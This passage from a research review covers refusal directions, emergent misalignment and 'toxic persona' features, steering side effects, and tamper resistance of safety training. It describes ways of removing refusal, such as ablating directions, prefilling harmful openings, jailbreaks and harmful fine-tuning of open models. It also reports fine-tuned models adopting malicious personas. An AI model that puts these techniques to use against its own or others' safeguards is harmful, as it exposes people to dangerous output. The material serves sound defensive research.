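Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the components of misalignment, which the direction from averaged activations does not identify. They measured how much each feature's average activity rose after harmful fine-tuning and selected about 1,000 features with large increases. They then steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly without making the model incoherent.

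The strongest of the ten features, which the team calls the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. In the main experiments, its activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. Several of the other features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic characters in fiction.

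These results suggest how training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior more broadly. Some of the characters that a model learns during pretraining are malicious. Strengthening such a character makes the wrong advice rewarded in training more likely, but it also makes the character's other behaviors more likely. The reasoning models' written reasoning gives this account some support, since models rewarded for bad advice sometimes described themselves there as having a "bad boy" persona.

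The ten features do not all have the same effect. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and also showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction. Misalignment therefore seems to have one dominant control and several weaker ones, which would also fit what Joad and colleagues found for refusal.

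A second round of training provides further evidence of a selector. The team took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct answers in small batches. After 35 steps on secure code, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. After 35 steps on good health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, the figure was 0.5 per cent. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so part of the specific habit remained after the broad character had changed back.

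Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and suppressed features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with a single feature made up to 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could bring misaligned models close to their original rates of misalignment. The team searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text related to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the view that the characters come from pretraining and that fine-tuning only changes how prominent they are.

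It is less certain how readily the effect occurs outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mistakes that people had made naturally, including wrong mathematics and vulnerable code, and saw less than 1 per cent misalignment as long as the model remained coherent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few good examples appeared to cure the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers standardised the data without changing its meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The similarity between successive weight updates did not reliably change when the behaviour did, which fits poorly with the idea that each switch moves the model along one fixed direction in the weights. Steering experiments in several models are still good evidence that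 the shared direction is not an accident of the data, but they don't show that ordinary training would often push a model along it.

### A test for a separate safety subspace

If safety training changed a few directions in the weights that nothing else used, developers could leave those directions alone in later fine-tuning. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

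They compared each model's weights before and after alignment training and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. Earlier researchers had treated these directions as the safety subspace. The team then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and split each new update into the parts inside and outside the subspace. As a control, they also split the updates using random subspaces of equal size.

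Neither useful nor harmful training produced updates concentrated in the supposed safety subspace. The share of an update inside it was about the same for both, and grew in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for a random subspace. But when the team kept only the part of the mathematics update inside the subspace, the model improved more than with an equally large part from a random subspace. Doing the same with the harmful update made the model more harmful.

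Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, and compare them to points where the model is especially sensitive to any change. A muscle with good leverage similarly moves the hand a long way whatever the person is trying to do.

A more realistic test used a mix of one part harmful examples to four parts mathematics. The table shows the results for the Qwen models with half of the directions kept. Harmfulness runs from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst.

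| Model | Mathematics score, strongest alignment directions | Mathematics score, random directions | Harmfulness, strongest alignment directions | Harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.69 | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.60 | 1.48 |

These figures support the conclusion less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. In all three models, the alignment directions raised harmfulness more than random ones did, but their advantage in mathematics shrank as model size increased and disappeared in the largest model. The differences are small and may be partly noise, but the directions may matter somewhat more for harm than for mathematics. However, when the team removed the directions instead of keeping them, harmfulness and mathematical ability both fell, so the subspace was not a usable filter for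 harm.

To test whether a safety subspace might still exist elsewhere in the weights, the team compared the main directions of the different updates. If safety had its own subspace, the updates from alignment training and harmful training should overlap most, because they push safety in opposite ways. All the updates overlapped more than chance would produce, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. In models that had received only safety training, the useful update overlapped more with the safety update than the harmful one did. Looking at layers one at a time did not reveal a separate subspace either.

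The team found the same lack of separation in activations. They recorded 5,000 activations for each of three sets of prompts, one mathematical and two harmful. The main directions for the two harmful sets were not consistently closer to each other than to those for the mathematical set.

This is compatible with the experiments in which a single direction controls refusal, although it seems to contradict them. The comparison of activations covers the directions that hold most of the squared size, and those need not be the ones that control behaviour. Two sets of activations can also vary along the same directions but have different averages, and the refusal direction is a difference between averages. For example, if one set contains (1, 10) and (1, −10) and the other contains (−1, 10) and (−1, −10), both vary only along the second coordinate, but the first coordinate separates them perfectly.

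The weight experiments provide stronger evidence because they tested what the directions do as well as how much they overlap. Their only useful training was in mathematics, which may not represent everything else a model learns. Even so, a model can evidently have a simple control over refusal in its activations even when the weights behind that control are not separate from those used for other tasks.

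## What redundancy means for robustness and steering

A language model's surplus of internal states could protect its behaviour from damage. It could also make the model harder to steer, since steering is itself a disturbance. The amount of protection depends on whether the redundant parts are copies of one another or different parts that can do the same job.

### Copies and substitutes

Motor control researchers use the word "redundancy" for both duplication and degeneracy, but Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, argue that the field should separate the two. They keep "redundancy" for duplication, in which the parts have the same effect on the outcome in every context. A system can lose one copy without harm, but a condition that stops one copy from working stops them all. In a degenerate system, the parts produce the same outcome in one context but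 work differently, so a disturbance can stop one and spare another. A hiker with two identical torches still has light after dropping one, but cold weather may drain both batteries, whereas a torch and a candle are less likely to fail together.

Paclet and Duprat's clearest example is a nerve circuit that drives the teeth in a crab's stomach. Researchers can start its rhythm by stimulating a particular neuron or applying a signalling chemical. The two rhythms look alike, but a hormone affected them differently, even though it acted on the same electrical current in the same neuron. A signal from a sensory nerve affected both rhythms in the same way. Researchers who had tried only the sensory signal would have had no reason to think the mechanisms differed. Paclet and Duprat therefore describe degeneracy as relative to a system, an output and a disturbance, much as a substance's solubility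 depends on the liquid.

Paclet and Duprat set three requirements for showing that a system is degenerate. Researchers must find several solutions that produce the same behaviour, describe how each works internally, and test them in contexts that were not used to select them. The last step is necessary because copies and substitutes look the same in the original context, so researchers cannot tell them apart by listing more solutions. None of the three influential studies that Paclet and Duprat review meets all three requirements.

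### The same test in a language model

Paclet and Duprat's requirements suggest a test for language models, although they do not propose one themselves. Researchers could start with two directions that each control refusals of ordinary harmful requests in English, such as the independent directions Wollschläger and colleagues found. They would then ablate one direction at a time and test the model on kinds of request not used to find either direction, such as requests in other languages, role-play, or a harmful task spread over several messages. If the directions were copies, ablating either one would always remove the same refusals. If they were degenerate, ablating one might remove mostly refusals in role-play, and ablating the other mostly refusals in Swahili. The crab circuit is a reason to try many kinds of request, because a single kind might not reveal the difference.

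The result would matter for safety. Suppose a model has two refusal mechanisms, each of which fails on 10 per cent of jailbreaks, and the model refuses if either one works. If the mechanisms are copies, they fail on the same jailbreaks and 10 per cent succeed, but if their failures are independent, only 1 per cent succeed.

The harmfulness and refusal directions affect judgements of harm differently, which is already some evidence of degeneracy. But most studies of refusal directions test them on requests much like the ones used to find them, and such tests cannot reveal this kind of difference.

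### How later layers compensate

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when they ablated one attention layer while a model recalled facts, another compensated. This surprised them because the effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might therefore lead it to develop backups.

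Some of the compensation comes from rescaling and doesn't require other parts of the model to respond to the damage. Before a model converts its last activation into probabilities, a step called LayerNorm rescales the activation to a standard size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that this step can partly repair the damage from ablating an attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), the first coordinate favours the right answer, and LayerNorm divides by the length, which is 5. The right answer then gets a score of 3/5 = 0.6. If ablating a head removes (1, 1), the activation becomes (2, 3) and its length falls to about 3.6, so the score falls to about 0.55. If LayerNorm still divided by 5, the score would fall to 0.4.

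Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the rest of the compensation is not a response either. They gave four models matching true and false statements and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons, which are single internal values with a fixed output direction, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the right answer. The team weakened this signal in steps and measured how much each of 81 later units supported the verdict. Most followed a straight line:

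support = a + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when their signal is reversed. The numbers a and γ are fixed for each unit, although a can differ between true and false statements. If a is 1 and γ is −3, the unit pushes against the signal, and the push weakens as the signal does. Its support for the right answer is therefore −2 in the normal model and 1 when λ is 0. A researcher who compared only those two states would see the unit switch from opposing the right answer to supporting it, and might mistake it for a backup that had come on.

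Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the units' support at strengths in between, whereas a backup that switched on only after serious damage would have produced a bend. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change. The evidence comes from one-word verdicts on simple facts and from units selected because their outputs promote or suppress words about truth, so other kinds of compensation may work differently.

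Layers also commonly oppose each other in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what each layer adds to the activation with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to oppose each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This pattern developed during pretraining. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly.

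The opposition is selective. Patrawala and colleagues examined the fifty strongest directions in a layer's contribution, which together held at least 15 per cent of its variance. The next layer cancelled some almost completely and strengthened others by about half. A nudge of 1 along a cancelled direction would therefore be close to 0 one layer later, while the same nudge along a strengthened direction would become about 1.5. They suggest that a layer adds several interpretations of a word and the next one removes those that do not fit the context, but they have not tested this. The opposition was absent in GPT-2, where other researchers have seen compensation after ablation, so it cannot be the only cause of compensation.

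These findings give two possible explanations for a behaviour that survives the ablation of a direction. The model may have a copy of the direction or a substitute for it. A part that normally opposes the behaviour may also oppose it less after the ablation, which would not show that the model has a second way of producing the behaviour.

### Basins that pull activations back

Language models usually go on writing coherent text after researchers disturb their activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this happens because the layers funnel activations towards regions that produce sensible output, as the shape of a body channels its movement. The paper's examples are a dead trout, which can swim upstream because turbulent water bends its body in a way that propels it forward, and a pair of mechanical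 legs with knees, which can walk down a slope without a motor.

To map these regions, the team took an activation x and a direction u at right angles to it, and moved around a circle:

x(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

‖x‖ is the length of the activation x, and x̂ is x scaled to length 1. The length stays constant around the circle, so only the direction changes. They passed every point through one or more layers and measured how far the output moved for each small step in the angle θ. If the output moves little, the layers are squeezing nearby activations together, in a region the team calls a basin. A barrier forms where the output moves a lot, because the layers pull nearby activations apart. With two directions instead of one, the circle becomes a sphere and the measurements form a map.

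The model's layers shrink variation within a basin, whereas variation within the uncontrolled manifold is harmless and can persist.

Finlayson and colleagues compared activations from ordinary text with artificial ones in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The most realistic imitations had the same average and the same correlations between coordinates as the real activations. Real activations and these imitations both lay in basins. On a circle drawn through two real activations, a barrier usually separated them, whereas two imitations generally shared a single basin. When one pair of each kind was chosen at random, the real pair had the higher barrier 94 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

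Real activations also generally grew in length through the layers, while the imitations shrank in many of them. After more layers, the imitations began to grow at a similar rate to real activations, which the team interprets as error correction. The change in length is indirect evidence of error correction, since an activation could grow at a normal rate without representing anything sensible.

Training shaped the model's layers as evolution shaped the trout's body, but the comparison is limited because the layers also do the model's computing. They are passive only in that no separate controller has to detect an error and trigger a correction.

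### Refusal and compliance as separate basins

The team also mapped the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct. When the model explained why the sky is blue, its activations lay in one basin, and many of the maps showed a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. When it refused to explain how to poison someone, its activations lay in the refusal basin.

They then asked about the sky again and steered only the first token of the answer, far enough to put its activations in the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations for later tokens tended to fall in the refusal basin without further steering. Researchers usually steer every token, so steering only the first could be less intrusive. But the example does not show that the basin alone kept the refusal going. A model that has begun a refusal is likely to continue it anyway, because its earlier words are part of its input.

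Basins would explain why a small nudge can do nothing while a slightly larger one reverses the behaviour. Suppose compliance is at −1 on a line, refusal is at 1, and each layer halves the activation's distance to the nearer point. If the activation starts at −1, a nudge of 0.9 moves it to −0.1 and later layers bring it back towards compliance, but a nudge of 1.1 moves it to 0.1 and later layers take it towards refusal.

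| Size of the nudge | Position after the nudge | Position three layers later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.925 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 2 |

The first nudge almost disappears. The second is twice as large and moves the activation across the boundary at zero, and the layers then move it most of the way to refusal. The third moves the activation so far that it is still outside its usual range three layers later, where the model may produce nonsense.

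Real models show this kind of flat region. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured the effect near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect, and larger ones had more. Models were more sensitive to directions for concepts such as wealth or gender than to mixtures of two such directions. The researchers described this with an exponent p, which is 2 if only the size of a change matters and higher if particular directions are special. Across six models, p was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones.

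The difference is small in practice. If a model is equally sensitive to two directions and p is 2.3, an equal mixture of them has to be only about 5 per cent larger than either one alone to have the same effect. Error correction may favour meaningful directions, but this result is not evidence that it ignores the others.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that opposition between layers is another reason weak steering fails. Earlier researchers sometimes had to raise a feature to ten times its highest normal value, perhaps because the next layer cancelled smaller increases. If so, steering might be easier along directions that the next layer doesn't cancel, but nobody has shown that this works better.

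### Recovery through the text

A model can also recover after steering has changed its answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while steering every token towards something irrelevant. Llama 3.3 70B, asked about probability and steered towards body positions, began to describe standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and returned to probability. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of trials, compared with less than 1 per cent for four smaller models. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

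This is more like correcting a movement after seeing it go wrong than like the passive mechanics of a trout. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of trials when the team gave it an off-topic opening, so it apparently detects the error mainly from the text it has already written. Telling the model to stop if it went off topic raised the rate of successful recovery under steering from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent.

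McKenzie and colleagues point out that this resistance could protect a model from an attacker who manipulates its activations, but could also undo steering that developers use for safety. The same is true of basins and opposition between layers, because none of these effects depends on why someone changed the activation.

### Choosing the strength for each token

If steering works by moving an activation into another basin, a fixed steering strength will fall short for some tokens and overshoot for others. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. They averaged the activations for Wikipedia articles in each language and used the difference as the steering direction. Maps that also included Greek showed one basin for each language, with English taking up the most space.

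Their adaptive method measures the basins along the steering direction separately for each token, then sets the strength to move the activation to the point in the next basin where the layers compress most. If the activation already seems to be in the Chinese basin, the method leaves it alone. The team compared this with the plain difference between the averages, a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 examples, and the best strength for each token, which they chose by trying many and looking at the results. The table shows how often the model's most probable next token was Chinese and how often it clearly belonged to another language. Punctuation and other neutral tokens make up the rest.

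| Method | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Tuned fixed strength | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive strength | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible strength | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

On web text outside Wikipedia, the adaptive method produced 4 per cent (3.1 percentage points) more Chinese tokens than the tuned strength and 19 per cent (1.6 percentage points) fewer tokens in other languages. The gains were smaller on Wikipedia, which also supplied the tuning examples. Tuning the strength, a single number, had already produced most of the improvement over the plain difference.

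The result supports the idea of basins because the method sets its steering strengths from the basins' shape, without any examples of successful steering. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison against a rule that also varies the strength from token to token but ignores basins, such as activation capping, which adjusts the strength to the activation using a fixed floor. The paper also does not compare the adaptive method, which steers along a straight line, with manifold steering, which changes the route.

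### A language direction that is sufficient but perhaps not necessary

Output language is a good test of what a direction does because researchers can easily check which language a model has written in. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for language directions in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion weights. For each layer, Srivastav ran principal component analysis on activations for translated sentence pairs and kept the component that best separated the two languages.

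Adding the direction was sufficient to switch the output language in all four model families. In one setting for Qwen 3.5 2B, it raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for a random change of the same size.

Ablation gave a less clear result. When the same model wrote in Chinese, about 89 per cent of its characters were Chinese, and ablating the direction in an early or middle layer hardly changed this. Ablating it in the last layer cut the share to 17.6 per cent. Srivastav concludes that the model then falls back on English, and that the direction is a useful but possibly unnecessary part of a broader representation of language.

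Compensation could explain the difference between layers. After an ablation in the middle of the model, later layers can rebuild the direction from the Chinese text, which is still accessible through attention. After an ablation in the last layer, no layers remain to rebuild it. Ablating the direction in every layer at once would test this explanation. If the model still wrote in Chinese, something other than the direction would have to be determining its output language.

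Steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in every model for which Srivastav reports the comparison. In Qwen 3.5 9B, 82.5 per cent of outputs steered from Chinese to English switched language without becoming repetitive, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other direction. Llama has a large English basin. If the other models do too, that could explain the pattern, since moving an activation into a small basin would take more precise steering than moving it into a large one.

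Steering also hurt task performance. Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5 2B to reason in Chinese while answering 200 school science questions written in English.

| Condition | Responses with reasoning in Chinese | Responses with a valid final answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Instruction to use Chinese | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
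| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With moderate steering, 92.5 per cent of the model's valid answers were correct, so most of the loss came from badly formatted answers rather than poor reasoning. Strong steering controlled the language perfectly but made the model useless, and measuring only the language would have made this look like the best setting.

### Why a vector for one trait can weaken refusal

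Steering can also damage behaviours with no obvious connection to its target. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy in six models. Under simple jailbreaks, some vectors raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to 57 percentage points, and others lowered it by up to 50. A trait's meaning did not reliably predict its effect. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models safer.

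The angle between the vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor. Suppose the refusal direction is (0, 1) and a vector for some trait is (4, −3). Steering with the vector adds 4 to the trait and subtracts 3 from refusal. In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between the vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in the vectors' effects on one type of jailbreak. In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, it explained only 2 per cent.

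An obvious fix is to remove the overlap, which would turn (4, −3) into (4, 0). Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that this helps less than you would expect from the example. They steered three models towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, and tried harmful requests alone and with six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average share of requests that succeeded.

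| Condition | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector without the refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vector with a learned correction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid 45 per cent of the damage in the larger Qwen model but only about 13 to 15 per cent in the other two. In Llama, the worst combination of trait and jailbreak did not improve, and 51 per cent of harmful requests still succeeded. Li and Kasneci attribute this to there being several refusal directions, so a given vector may disturb one other than the standard one.

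They therefore used optimisation to find a better direction to remove from each vector. The search aimed to restore refusals of harmful requests while largely preserving the vector's intended effect and the answers to harmless requests. This brought harmful answers below their original level in both Qwen models and close to it in Llama. It also worked against three kinds of jailbreak that the search had not used.

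Averaged over the tests, the corrected vectors had 105 per cent of the original vectors' intended effect in the smaller Qwen model, 88 per cent in the larger one and 113 per cent in Llama. Part of the increase in the smaller Qwen model and Llama may come from restoring the vector to its original length after the removal. In the example, (4, 0) would become (5, 0), which steers more strongly towards the trait than the original vector did. False refusals of ordinary requests hardly changed, but on harmless questions that sound dangerous, the corrected vectors made Llama refuse up to about 4 percentage points more often than the original vectors did.

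### The price of a shared control

When many behaviours share a control, researchers can find it with a few hundred examples and adjust it with one vector. But a vector meant for one behaviour can then easily change the others.

The learned corrections suggest that the traits damage refusal in overlapping ways. The directions that Li and Kasneci removed for different traits had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. They also averaged the three directions for Qwen 2.5 7B and removed the result from a sycophancy vector that they had not used to find it. Steering with that vector then raised the rate of successful harmful requests by 4.7 percentage points instead of 10.6. A correction made specifically for sycophancy brought the rate 5.5 points below its level without steering. Developers could therefore reuse part of a correction but would still have to adjust it for each vector.

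Removing more directions did not separate the intended effect from the harmful answers more cleanly. For power-seeking in the same model, removing two directions instead of one lowered the rate of harmful answers by another 1.9 percentage points but cut the intended effect by more than half. When the search was run on Llama without the limits on side effects, it found a correction that prevented nearly all harmful answers by making the model refuse about half of the harmless requests as well.

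The two goals conflict more as developers push further for safety. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the original power-seeking vector raised the success rate of harmful requests by 9.9 percentage points. A cautious correction turned this increase into a 2.7-point decrease while losing only 7 per cent of the vector's effect on power-seeking. A more aggressive correction lowered the success rate by a further 1.3 points but removed more than half of the remaining effect on power-seeking.

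## What it means for the tamper resistance of safety training

A safety disposition is a trained tendency that makes a model safer, such as refusing harmful requests. Its tamper resistance is how well it survives changes to the model's weights or activations. If a few shared directions control refusal, they should be easy to damage, but developers would also know what to protect. How much this reliance on a few directions matters depends on whether the person changing the model is trying to make it less safe.

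### Accidental wear and deliberate removal

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accidental from malicious tampering. Tampering is accidental when, for example, a company fine-tunes a model on harmless data and finds that it now refuses less. Someone who wants harmful answers tampers deliberately, and can keep trying until an attempt works.

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusal by accident. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only harmless data. Of these, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the original model did. Collections of general instructions and answers usually weakened refusal, while mathematics and medical questions mostly did not. For example,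 Llama 3.1 8B started to help with a request for instructions on robbing a bank after training on one general collection, but still refused after training on mathematics problems.

A model might refuse less because it no longer recognises harm, or because it recognises harm and answers anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original models' activations, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers separated the two about as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last formatting token before the answer, the separation fell to a median of 38 per cent of its original size where refusal had weakened, and 87 per cent where it had not. The more a model's compliance rose, the less separation remained at that token, with a rank correlation of −0.87.

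Some of this change is unrelated to harm, since a classifier for request length also separated requests less well at the last formatting token, though this decline tracked refusal less closely. Harmless fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken the link between judging a request harmful and refusing it, while leaving the judgement readable. This fits the earlier evidence that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. It also suggests that companies hosting fine-tuned models could add a safeguard by reading the judgement at the end of the request and blocking the answer themselves.

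Safety training has proved easy to remove deliberately from open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that six training steps on harmful examples raised one model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, five of which had special defences. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and excluded attacks that lowered a model's score on a general-knowledge test by more than a tenth. Every model's highest harmfulness score was above 0.74.

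A company that fine-tunes models for its customers controls the training and can add protections to it, but once the weights are public, the only protections are those the developer built in before release.

### What each position predicts

If a single direction controls refusal, disabling that direction is enough to disable refusal, but developers also have only one direction to monitor and hold in place during fine-tuning.

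If many directions control refusal, an attacker may have to remove more of them, and a defender has to find and protect more. But how the directions work together matters more than how many there are. If each direction can sustain refusal alone, removing one leaves refusal intact, but if refusal needs all of them, removing any one disables it. Ordinary refusal looks more like the second case. Wollschläger and colleagues found many refusal directions in each model, but ablating any one of the more effective ones was enough to remove many refusals.

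The failure to find a separate safety subspace suggests that safety depends on the same weights as everything else a model learns. If so, developers cannot protect those weights without also limiting useful learning, and useful fine-tuning would always risk damaging refusal.

### Spreading refusal over more tokens

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When they compared chat models with their base versions on harmful answers, the predicted probabilities for each token differed far more at the start than later. When asked for something harmful, Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96 per cent of the time. The base model gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of such requests, but to only 2 per cent when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Changing the opening is therefore nearly enough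 to make a model without safety training look safe.

Training can stop there because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.001 and the rest are almost certain to follow, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.001. The model looks safe, but anyone who supplies the first token will probably get the rest. Ordinary safety training does little to correct this, because people rarely write examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal.

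Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Some refusals came at the start of the response and others after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The researchers also mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities. The table shows how often four kinds of attack succeeded.

| Attack | Original model | After training on recovery examples |
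|---|---|---|
| Answer started with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer started with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed settings for picking tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general usefulness hardly changed. It also lost less safety than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data. Harmful fine-tuning still worked, although less often in several cases.

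*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, across three models, training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method did. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale.

These results don't show that refusal now uses more directions, because a single direction could stay active throughout a long answer. They do fit Labunets's proposal that repetitive openings keep refusal low-dimensional, because such openings matter most if safety training mainly adjusts the first few words.

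### Spreading refusal over more directions

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) try to give a model several ways to refuse, so that it still refuses if one is disabled. They call ordinary refusal "fail-open" because a partial failure leads to a harmful answer. They first find a direction whose ablation stops the model refusing, then train the model to refuse while that direction is ablated, so it has to learn another way to refuse. Next they find a new direction, ablate both, and train again, for ten rounds in all. Throughout, they train the model to keep its original answers to harmless requests.

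In Llama 3 8B, ablating all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0 to 1 per cent. In a comparison model, Coalson and Hong ablated only the newest direction in each round, so the model could still rely on earlier ones. That model also had several directions that could each cause refusals, but ablating all ten raised its rate of harmful answers to 97 per cent. Having many directions therefore did not protect a model unless it had also learned to refuse without the others.

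Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the method cut the average success rate from about 28 to 1.6 per cent. Four other defences averaged between 2.1 and 11.1 per cent. The best of them trains models to withstand disturbances to their activations without deliberately creating new refusal directions, and its results were not statistically different from the new method's. Adding refusal directions is evidently not the only way to resist jailbreaks, although Coalson and Hong's models refused fewer harmless requests.

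Different training produced a model whose refusal did not depend on one direction, which supports the view that the low dimension of refusal is partly a product of training. However, the experiment does not show that the model has ten controls for refusal. The last five directions were hardly active when the model read harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds produced mechanisms that no linear direction captures.

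### Why resisting ablation is not resisting training

Having ten ways of refusing doesn't necessarily make a model harder to fine-tune into compliance, even if it makes refusal harder to ablate. Ablation removes chosen directions and leaves the rest, while fine-tuning adjusts all the trainable weights that contribute to the error, whether or not anyone knows which directions they affect.

Suppose a model refuses whenever a score is above zero, and the score is a weighted sum of signals, each with value 1 and weight 1. With one signal, the score is 1, and ablating one direction stops refusal. With ten signals, the score is 10, and an attacker has to ablate all ten directions. But if each training step lowers every weight by 0.1, the score reaches zero after ten steps in both cases, because the extra signals increase the starting score and the speed at which it falls by the same factor.

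The example shows that extra pathways don't necessarily slow an attacker down, but they still could in real models, which are more complex. A real model's pathways might also meet at a later stage, such as the one that chooses the first word of the answer. Fine-tuning could then weaken refusal there without changing the separate pathways. The result from Cao and colleagues makes this plausible, since harmless fine-tuning left the judgement of harm readable early on but changed what the classifier read just before the answer.

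One of the defended models that Hossain and colleagues tested had learned to keep refusing while its refusal direction was ablated. It still scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under the worst of nine attacks, eight of which were forms of fine-tuning. This is good evidence that resistance to ablation does not carry over to training. It is weaker evidence about models with many independent pathways, because the defence strengthens refusal against the loss of one direction and does not deliberately build several.

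Coalson and Hong's main tests used jailbreaks and ablation, so they don't show whether the defence would survive an attacker's training. They found that a low-rank update with about 5 per cent as many parameters as the model has weights could install the defence. Reversing the sign of that update would cancel it, so a low-rank update that removes the defence must exist. However, removing the defence would only return the model to its ordinary refusals, and an attacker's training might not find such an update quickly.

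A direct test would be to train copies of one model to have one, three or ten independent refusal pathways, matched for how firmly they refuse at the start. Researchers would then fine-tune all the copies in the same way and compare how long refusal lasted. If it lasted longer in the copies with more pathways, raising the dimension of refusal would also defend against fine-tuning.

### Holding refusal in place during fine-tuning

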